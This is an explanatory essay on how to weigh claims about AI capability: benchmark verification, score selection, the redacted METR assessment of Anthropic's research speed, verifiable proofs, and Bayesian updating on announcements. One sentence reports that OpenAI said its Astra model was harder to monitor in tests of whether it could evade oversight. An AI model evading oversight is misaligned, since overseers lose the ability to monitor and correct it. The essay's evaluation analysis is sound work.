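A human baseline shows whether a score is impressive, provided that people and machines worked under the same conditions. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) tested hundreds of people and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved within two attempts, the number AI models get. People can therefore solve every task, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all, because different people may have solved different tasks. This selection rule doesn't show whether a system that scores 60% is better or worse than the average participant.

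Tools can also distort the comparison. In the experiment where Astra could run code, it wrote maze solvers and small software libraries for individual ARC-AGI-3 games. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Does the result repeat?

A developer who runs a test many times and publishes the best result will overstate the system's ability without falsifying anything. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 120 puzzles. Its average score is 50%, but chance moves a typical run by four or five points in either direction. The best of 20 runs will be around 58%.

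Choosing the best answer to each question from several attempts inflates the score much more. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Choosing the best answer is legitimate if the system can recognize which of its answers is correct, but not if the developer uses the answer key to pick it.

ARC Prize published 12 results for Astra on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, covering six levels of reasoning effort in each of two setups. In OpenAI's preferred setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI advertised the highest of the six, but choosing it over the others made little difference.

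In the standard setup, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the settings, and it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Quoting only the 62.7% would leave out this variation. The Next Web also points out that the widely quoted comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% uses scores from two different setups. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

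Other figures in OpenAI's launch announcement changed after publication. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that some of the changes favored Astra. According to The Next Web's account of that reporting, Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%.

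OpenAI said that scores on most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, setup and run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was more charitable because scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, but he thought companies should state what had changed.

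Repeating a test can be expensive. ARC Prize's 12 Astra runs cost about $360,000 altogether at the prices it lists. A repeated result shows that luck and selective reporting don't explain the score, but every run will have the same error if the questions have leaked or the marking is wrong.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

The ARC Prize Foundation has turned many of these precautions into rules. The foundation explained in *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* that companies were quoting ARC scores at launches and while raising money, although they had chosen different questions and prompts. It now counts a score as verified only if it comes from an official test on hidden questions.

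ARC Prize's staff run the test on models from large companies. Its testing policy requires the provider to agree not to keep any of the questions. The model has no web search or other tools unless the published settings say so. Staff use a single run rather than an average of several. Companies must also earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push them to build a generally useful product rather than one tuned to a benchmark.

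A start-up can't use that route, but it can post its result on a community leaderboard. The foundation doesn't normally verify scores there, though it may select a few extraordinary ones for checking. The developer must publish the whole solution. Staff then audit the code, replace the public questions with hidden ones and start the program with one click. The program must finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. Any outside model it uses must be available to the public, and the foundation may reject a submission that needs manual intervention. These rules make it hard to hide human help or a secretly borrowed model.

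The foundation also compares the public and hidden scores, which must be within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 limit is so strict that a legitimate system could fail through bad luck, because three points on a set of 120 tasks is fewer than four tasks.

AI laboratories donate to the foundation, which discloses the donations and gives donors no special access or control over results. An academic panel reviews its methods but not each score. The questions used for commercial models are only "semi-private", because they pass through the companies' servers and the foundation relies on the companies not to keep them. The policy limits every semi-private run to $10,000, yet all 12 Astra runs cost more than $17,000, and the policy contains no explanation for the exception.

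Official scores can be too low as well. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with its latest API and two extra settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that setups built for the benchmark are not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

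### Surprising results that held up

In November 2025 a start-up called Poetiq announced that it had beaten Google on ARC-AGI-2. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3* reported that the company had six employees and no model of its own. The earlier case of Reflection 70B gave good reason to doubt the claim.

The foundation tested Poetiq's system on the semi-private questions and confirmed a score of 54%, up from the previous best of 45% by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Poetiq's system also cost less, at $30.57 per problem compared with $77.16, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

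Poetiq had openly said it was using other companies' models. Its software prompted Gemini 3 Pro for a solution, analyzed the feedback and prompted it for improvements until the software rated the answer good enough. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task, so the added software raised the score by 23 points at about 38 times the cost. Poetiq published its code and claimed a score on a named test, which is much easier to verify than a claim of AGI.

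The 54% score was real, but there is some doubt about what it means. Gemini 3 had already learned ARC's colors, and familiarity with the format may have helped Poetiq's system too. ARC Prize also noted that the improvement software it was seeing at the time was specific to one kind of problem.

A tester who rejected every result that looked too good would have been wrong about o3 and Astra as well.

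In mathematics, testers can avoid most of these problems by checking the answer itself. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. A proof checker confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. The proof is valid however many times the AI failed first, and the AI couldn't have memorized it because no earlier proof existed. But the check doesn't show how much of the work the AI did, and VentureBeat notes that human researchers still supply the initial strategies.

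### From announcement to repeated test

The scale below ranks claims by how thoroughly outsiders have tested them. A higher level doesn't mean the claim is more likely to be true, because a good test can also refute it.

| Level | What outsiders have | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An announcement | Integral AI | Untested |
| 2 | Public material, but not the claimed system | Prothean Systems | The material contradicts the claim |
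| 3 | A system they can run | Reflection 70B | Testers did not get the announced scores |
| 4 | An official test on hidden questions | o3, Poetiq, Astra | High scores confirmed, though Astra's depends on the setup |
| 5 | Repeated tests by independent groups | None of these systems | |

The Riemann proof isn't a system, so it doesn't quite fit the scale, but it could easily reach level 5, since anyone with the proof file can run the checker again. Level 5 is harder for AI systems to reach. Keeping questions hidden protects a test from memorization, but it also prevents other groups from repeating the test, because only the owner and a few trusted parties have the questions. A second organization would have to write its own hidden questions of the same kind and test the system on those.

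## How claims about unreleased systems are checked

Outsiders can't run a hidden test on a model that a company has not released, and the leading laboratories have such models. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, which the company had just put on sale. The lack of an AGI product is therefore weak evidence that nobody has built AGI. A product shows roughly what a company could do when it finished that model, possibly months ago. Rumors about hidden systems spread easily because customers have almost no evidence to counter them.

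### A rumor with nothing to check

In January 2025, posts on X claimed that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Altman had written on his blog early that month that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and on January 19 Axios reported that he would soon privately brief US officials. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the following month, "nor have we built it", and told his followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100.

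The rumor didn't describe the system, name anyone who had used it or mention a task it could do, so little short of inspecting OpenAI's computers could have refuted it. Altman was at least in a position to know, and OpenAI did not release AGI in February. But he used the same undefined term as the rumor, and he had an interest in the answer because the arrival of AGI had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

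Better evidence came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and it showed fairly steady progress. If OpenAI had had AGI in January, it would probably have had something more impressive to sell seven months later. A more specific rumor, such as that an internal model has solved a certain problem or will go on sale in March, can be proved false much sooner.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

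Outsiders can learn much more if a company gives an assessor internal access, as Anthropic did with METR in 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

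Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR therefore did not test the models and relied on Anthropic's records and staff. Inventing records that stayed consistent through eleven weeks of questioning would have been difficult, but Anthropic could more easily have left something out.

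One useful record was the date each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones and see progress that launch dates alone would not have shown.

To measure progress, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so a model scores highly if it succeeds where most others fail. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew the public chart under other assumptions, one of which appears in the last row of this table:

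| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| A one-time jump with the Mythos models, then a new trend | 1.63 after the jump |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about task difficulty. Changing that assumption alone can move the estimate from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

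METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their scores would then have made the earlier models look better than they were, and the combined figure would understate the acceleration. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

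The unreleased models are most useful for distinguishing a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The newer internal models continue the steeper rise, which makes that argument hard to maintain. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a moderate acceleration also fits the data quite well. That would mean less progress in the next year than in the last, because the jump would not recur.

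Most of METR's team concluded that the pace was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025. The conclusion applies to "well-specified tasks", whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that messier work may not have accelerated as much. Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with work inside OpenAI and Google is a reason to take that warning seriously.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

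METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, though it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Readers can therefore check this estimate less than any other part of the report, though it was one reason the AI Futures Project forecast superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

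*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also contains evidence against a rumor that Anthropic already has such a system. It reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the central steps of model training. A company in that position would not give up all its human researchers to keep its AI. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon, so this evidence will go out of date quickly.

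### What a reader can infer from a redacted report

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information.

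Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the report harder to check.

The published benchmark analysis alone gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's judgment that the pace has roughly doubled also draws on evidence that nobody else can see, so accepting it means trusting METR to have weighed that evidence well. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

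That trust has some basis. Anthropic could remove METR's evidence but not rewrite its conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own forecast. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and Anthropic chose which requests to grant. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may have benefited from a finding of fast progress.

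The redacted evidence seems to have supported METR's conclusion without settling it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz infers from the report that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the methods might speed up its competitors, gives him some support because it suggests the methods are useful, but a method can be commercially valuable without doubling the pace of progress.

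METR found no bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which concerns its future progress. An outsider therefore can't tell whether METR looked closely at each possible obstacle and found it small, or simply saw no sign of trouble.

The terms of access vary even between METR's reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto its publication but made no redactions. An unredacted review is thus not necessarily more thorough. The November assessment has many gaps partly because METR saw much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

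### METR's reviews of Anthropic's own reports

METR's earlier reviews show why readers should ask for more than a company's own conclusion. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this.

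A survey of how staff used the model was a major weakness in Anthropic's case. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automated anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

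METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of reports was informative because the model was on sale, and customers would probably have noticed if it could replace researchers in some field. For an unreleased model, a lack of such reports would have been much weaker evidence.

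In August Anthropic published another risk report, in which it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

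The difference between 1.97 and two matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. A small measurement error can change whether the company has to treat the threshold as crossed.

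In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani.

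METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk both times, but found problems with the company's public statements. The August wording made AI's contribution look smaller than the private evidence suggested. A company may exaggerate its technology to impress investors, as people usually suspect, but it may also prefer to report a number below the threshold at which it has promised to take precautions. Official statements about unreleased models may therefore err in either direction.

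### Why staff are poor judges of their own speed

Employees who use an unreleased model every day can estimate how much it helps them, but their estimates may be unreliable. In October, Anthropic's staff voted in informal Slack polls using emoji reactions, and the average answer was that the company's best internal model sped up their work about 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier survey of 130 employees, in March, the median answer was that the Mythos Preview model multiplied their output by four, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

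One reason for doubt is a trial that METR ran with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. METR randomly assigned their tasks to be done with or without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programmers took 20% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

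The programmers in the trial had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March, their estimated fourfold gain was actually about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether the error carries over to different people using much better models. The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers, but it still shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

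METR has had trouble repeating the measurement. Its next experiment, begun in August 2025, lost many potential participants who did not want to work without AI, and recruiting a comparison group gets harder as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure.

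Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI, far more than the 130 in Anthropic's survey. A larger sample reduces chance errors, but if most people overestimate their speed, the average will still be too high.

Even an accurate answer about personal speed would not show how fast the company is improving its models. A researcher who can prepare an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. The skipped experiments were presumably less promising, so running ten times as many experiments does not produce ten times as many discoveries.

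Company records avoid some of these problems but have others. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

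Suppose a standard economic formula relates research output to code and everything else a researcher does, with code given a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises 1.6-fold. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

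Cotra makes the best argument for taking the staff's estimates seriously. She estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times the labor, which she notes "lines up surprisingly well" with the staff's figure of 12. The match somewhat supports both figures, but Cotra's calculation has a wide range and assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, which is the point in dispute.

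To make such surveys easier to judge, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that Anthropic publish the question it asked and how long people spent answering, and state whether it considers the survey meaningful. It also recommends that Anthropic give its own view and those of key individuals on a precisely defined measure of acceleration, even if the company has to withhold some of the reasons.

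### Output that anyone can check

Outsiders can also check some results from an unreleased model without trusting the company or seeing the model. A mathematical proof written in Lean, a proof-checking language, is the clearest case. Lean checks the proof, so readers only have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one the company announced.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a way of encrypting data that should resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the proofs had been checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The main result was a much faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems. Lean could confirm that the theorem was true but not how much it mattered,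 so a panel of cryptographers then assessed it and found that it does not break the encryption standards used in the United States.

Some results outside mathematics are almost as easy to verify. Widely used American encryption standards rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal model had traced the seeds in less than half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of matching one.

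These results are much stronger evidence of an unreleased model's ability than a rumor or a staff poll. Someone at Anthropic could have solved the problems and credited the model. But people had already searched for the source of the seeds without success, and a secret human solver becomes less plausible with each new result in a different field.

A proof shows only that the system succeeded at least once. If a company tries its model on 1,000 open problems and the model solves 20, the company can publish those 20 proofs without disclosing the 980 failures. The proofs also don't show how much computing power the model used, how much its developers helped choose the problems, or whether a single system found all the results.

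Success on such problems is also weak evidence of general ability, since developers can train AI on automatic feedback wherever a computer can check the answers. There is no such feedback for decisions like whom to hire or which research project to pursue for the next year. METR's interviews at Anthropic were still under way in October when the company announced that its internal model had solved the puzzle of the seeds. METR understood from the interviews that AI could not yet take over the most important parts of training its successor.

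## How far a claim should move a forecast

When outsiders can neither run a system nor check its output, their only evidence that it exists is someone's claim. How far that claim should move a forecast depends on how probable the system was beforehand, and on how often people make such claims when they are true and when they are false.

### Hume's maxim as arithmetic

In 1748 David Hume argued that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles* (Millican, 2025) explains that Hume disagreed with John Locke and held that experience is the only rational guide, both to how reliable testimony is and to how such events usually go.

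Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, calls both the interpretation and the assessment of Hume's argument highly controversial. One common reading is easy to write as a formula. If H is the hypothesis that the event happened and R is the report of it, the report makes H more likely than not when

P(R | H) × P(H) > P(R | not H) × P(not H)

*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes a source by two conditional probabilities. P(R | H) is the probability that the source reports a claim if it is true, and P(R | not H) is the probability that it reports the claim if it is false. For a perfect truth-teller, these are 1 and 0. For a "randomizer", they are equal, so its report doesn't change the forecast. Most company spokespeople are somewhere between these two cases.

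### A start-up announces HLMI

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster gives a start-up a 0.001 chance of having built HLMI. She thinks it would announce that it had with probability 0.9 if this were true and 0.02 if it were false.

Out of 100,000 such start-ups, 100 would have HLMI, and 90 of those would announce it. Of the 99,900 without it, 1,998 would announce it anyway. Only 90 of the 2,088 announcements would be true, so after hearing one she should give the start-up about a 4% chance of having HLMI.

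Outsiders then offer to test the system on a wide range of human work, using questions the start-up has never seen.

| What the start-up does | Probability if it has HLMI | Probability if it doesn't | Chance that it has HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses outside tests | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 0.5% |
| Takes the held-out test and passes | 0.9 | 0.01 | about 80% |
| Takes the held-out test and fails | 0 | 0.09 | 0% |

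Of the 90 start-ups with HLMI, 81 pass, along with about 20 that don't have it. (The zero for failing is a simplification, since a real system could have a bad day.)

In this example, the probability that a start-up has HLMI rises from 0.1% to about 0.5% if it announces a system and then refuses tests, even though the refusal is suspicious. A start-up with HLMI is five times as likely to do both as one without it, because so few start-ups without HLMI announce anything.

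The starting value of 0.001 is probably too high. By the earlier calculation, the 2023 survey's curve leaves about a 2% chance that HLMI exists somewhere in secret. If 20 companies shared that chance equally, each would have 0.1%, which is the starting value. If 500 start-ups shared it equally, each would have 0.004%, and the same announcement would raise that only to about 0.2%. A leading laboratory should get a much larger share, so its probability after the same announcement should be higher.

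### The rate of false announcements

The 4% answer depends heavily on the 0.02 probability that a start-up without HLMI would claim to have it. If that probability were 0.2, the chance that a claim was true would be below 0.5%, and if it were 0.001, the chance would be 47%. The 0.9 probability that a start-up with HLMI would announce it matters much less, since raising it to 1 only increases the answer from 4.3% to 4.8%.

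People make false announcements more often when they gain from being believed and lose little if they are caught. Announcing "AGI" without defining it carries almost no risk, because nobody can prove the claim false. Statements against a company's interest are more credible. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged at the Astra launch that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that it called the decline serious. The company had no obvious reason to invent this.

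The penalty for a false statement also depends on where a company makes it. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its claims carry more weight than remarks at a press briefing. But investors can also sue if a company omits a risk, so companies tend to list risks that may never happen.

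A speaker's record also matters. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses Henry, who tells one improbable story after another. Each story can be evidence only for the event it describes, but together the stories are evidence that Henry is a liar. A single improbable report doesn't show this pattern.

Suppose 90% of company heads are careful and would falsely announce HLMI 1% of the time, while the other 10% are boastful and would do so half the time. A head we know nothing about then has about a 6% chance of making a false announcement. Once he has made one, he has an 85% chance of being boastful and a 42% chance of doing it again. The likelihood ratio of his announcements therefore falls from 15 for the first to two for the next.

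This reasoning becomes circular if the forecaster judges the speaker only by whether she agrees with the claim. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) concerns how people revise their trust in a source according to how well its reports fit what they already believe. Someone certain that HLMI is decades away could lose trust in everyone who reports progress and so never learn from them. The forecaster should revise her trust mainly on the basis of claims she can verify independently.

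Discrediting a speaker also doesn't show that the claim is false. In *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019), a credible witness raises the court's belief in a hypothesis, while a discredited witness has little or no effect. A forecaster who decides that the start-up would have announced HLMI whether or not it had built it should return to 0.1%, not to zero.

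### What makes evidence extraordinary

Astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the phrase "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", though others had expressed the idea before him. Weinberg (2024), in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, argues that whether the principle is sound depends on what "extraordinary" means.

A claim is extraordinary if the odds against it are long, and evidence is extraordinary if it would very rarely appear were the claim false. The odds against the start-up having HLMI were 999 to 1, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 999 to make the claim more likely than not. The announcement has a ratio of 45 and the test 90. Neither is enough alone, but their product is 4,050. Several fairly ordinary pieces of evidence can therefore make an extraordinary claim likely, provided that each could have turned out differently even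 after the others were known.

Evidence can also look impressive without being extraordinary in this sense. A video of a robot has a ratio near one if any competent studio could have made it. When Anthropic's model traced the seeds behind American encryption standards, the result was an unremarkable-looking string of digits, but nobody could have matched it by luck.

Readers believe a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number that had a one-in-14-million chance of being drawn, even if the paper misprints 1% of numbers. A misprint could have produced any of millions of wrong numbers, so it was very unlikely to produce this one. False claims about AI are less varied, because nearly everyone who wants to exaggerate a system claims that it is AGI. The main reason to doubt such a claim may be that it is so attractive to make, rather than that AGI is improbable.

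A person can follow the rule and still be wrong. Hume described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and Hume thought the prince had reasoned correctly about something outside his experience.

### From the claim to the arrival distribution

Let q be the probability that someone has already reached the milestone, taking all the evidence into account. With probability 1 − q nobody has, and the forecaster's old curve applies after she removes the years that have passed. The new curve is

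F_new(t) = q + (1 − q) × (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

where s is the present and t is any later date. The table applies this to the 2023 survey's HLMI curve, which gives a 45% chance by 2047 if HLMI does not exist yet. For now it assumes that no other company could have HLMI in secret.

| What the forecaster knows | q | Chance of HLMI by 2047 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0.1% | 45% | 2056 |
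| The start-up announced HLMI | 4.3% | 47% | 2052 |
| It announced HLMI and refused tests | 0.5% | 45% | 2056 |
| It announced HLMI and passed the test | 80% | 89% | already past |

(The median years use the same straight-line approximation as before, so the true ones are probably a few years earlier.)

An announcement that is probably false still moves the median four years earlier because the curve is so flat around its midpoint. The chance of HLMI by 2047 rises by only two percentage points, which is a better measure of how much she has learned.

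If other companies could have HLMI in secret, q has to include that chance. With a 4.3% chance for the start-up and an independent 2% chance for everyone else, q is 1 − 0.957 × 0.98, or about 6%.

### Several reports from one source

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives a rule for reports that repeat one another. The rule traces each report to its "roots", the separate pieces of evidence it rests on, and counts each root once, no matter how many reports repeat it.

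Fried and Franzen both reported Greg Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing. Their two reports are good evidence of what he said, but Brockman is only one witness to whether OpenAI had AGI. In the start-up example, a forecaster who counted two articles about one announcement as separate announcements would get 67% instead of 4%.

Much of the commentary on METR's assessment of Anthropic also relies on a single source, the assessment itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered the central finding significant despite its limits. Cotra, Mowshowitz and Brinsa also wrote about the assessment within a week of its publication. They make different arguments, and Cotra adds Anthropic's statement from the S-1, but none of them measured the acceleration again.

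Separate pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. Suppose the start-up's chief scientist repeats the founder's announcement. If she would do so with probability 0.95 when the announcement is true and 0.8 when it is false, her support raises the probability that it is true only from 4.3% to 5.1%.

*When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) models reports that "stand or fall together", so finding one false makes the other less reliable. A company's launch figures are probably like this, because the same people prepare them under the same pressure. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) counted five figures that changed after the Astra launch. Those changes are a reason to trust the rest of OpenAI's table slightly less, but not to doubt the score that ARC Prize itself measured.

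### Silence

Silence is evidence when someone would probably have spoken if the claim were true. Its likelihood ratio is

(1 − P(E | H)) / (1 − P(E | not H))

where E is the evidence that failed to appear. Suppose a start-up with HLMI would give a convincing public demonstration within six months with probability 0.7, and one without it would manage this with probability 0.05. Six months of silence then has a ratio of 0.3/0.95, or about a third, which lowers the 4.3% to 1.4%. If a start-up with HLMI had strong reasons for secrecy and would give a demonstration only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 0.95 and the silence would mean almost nothing.

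Anthropic's redactions leave a gap in METR's assessment, but they alone are little evidence of whether progress had doubled or had sped up only slightly. Anthropic told METR that it made them to keep useful information from competitors, and that reason applies in either case. The assessment also lacks tests on unreleased models, but this doesn't count as a refusal by Anthropic, since METR did not ask for access to them.

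The start-up has less of an excuse, because outsiders can test a system on hidden questions without learning how it works. The company would still have to trust them with access.

### A real system that is weaker than described

The start-up example has so far treated announcements as either true or false, but many false announcements describe a real system that does less than its developer says. Suppose half of the 1,998 false announcements come from start-ups with such a system and half from start-ups with nothing much. If 19 of the 20 false claimants that pass the test have a weaker system, the 101 passes consist of 81 start-ups with HLMI, 19 with something weaker and one with nothing much. A start-up that passes therefore has a 99% chance of having a real and capable system, but only an 80% chance of having HLMI.

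The choice of test matters more here than for exposing frauds. If 300 of the 999 weaker systems could pass the test, a pass would leave only a 21% chance of HLMI.

A system that is strong but falls short of HLMI should also change the second half of the formula, which covers the case where the claim is false. If a small start-up came close to HLMI, the milestone is probably nearer than the forecaster thought, so she shouldn't reuse her old curve for that case. If she raises the chance of HLMI by 2047 in that case from 45% to 70%, her overall figure after a pass becomes 94% instead of 89%.

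ARC Prize scored Astra at 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. A forecaster who only judges whether the 99.9% is "true" or "false" misses the useful information, which is that Astra improved greatly on its predecessor in both setups.

### A declaration that added little

By the time most people heard that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI, they could also read Astra's test scores. A forecaster therefore has to judge how much his belief adds to the evidence from those scores.

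Suppose that after seeing the scores she gives a 10% chance that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. She thinks there is a 60% chance that Brockman would make his remarks if it does and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which raises her estimate to 14%. These numbers are invented too, but a much higher ratio would be hard to justify. Brockman had a commercial motive, gave no definition that anyone could hold him to, and had already said much the same before the launch. He also cited the ARC-AGI-3 result, so part of his testimony rests on evidence she has already counted.

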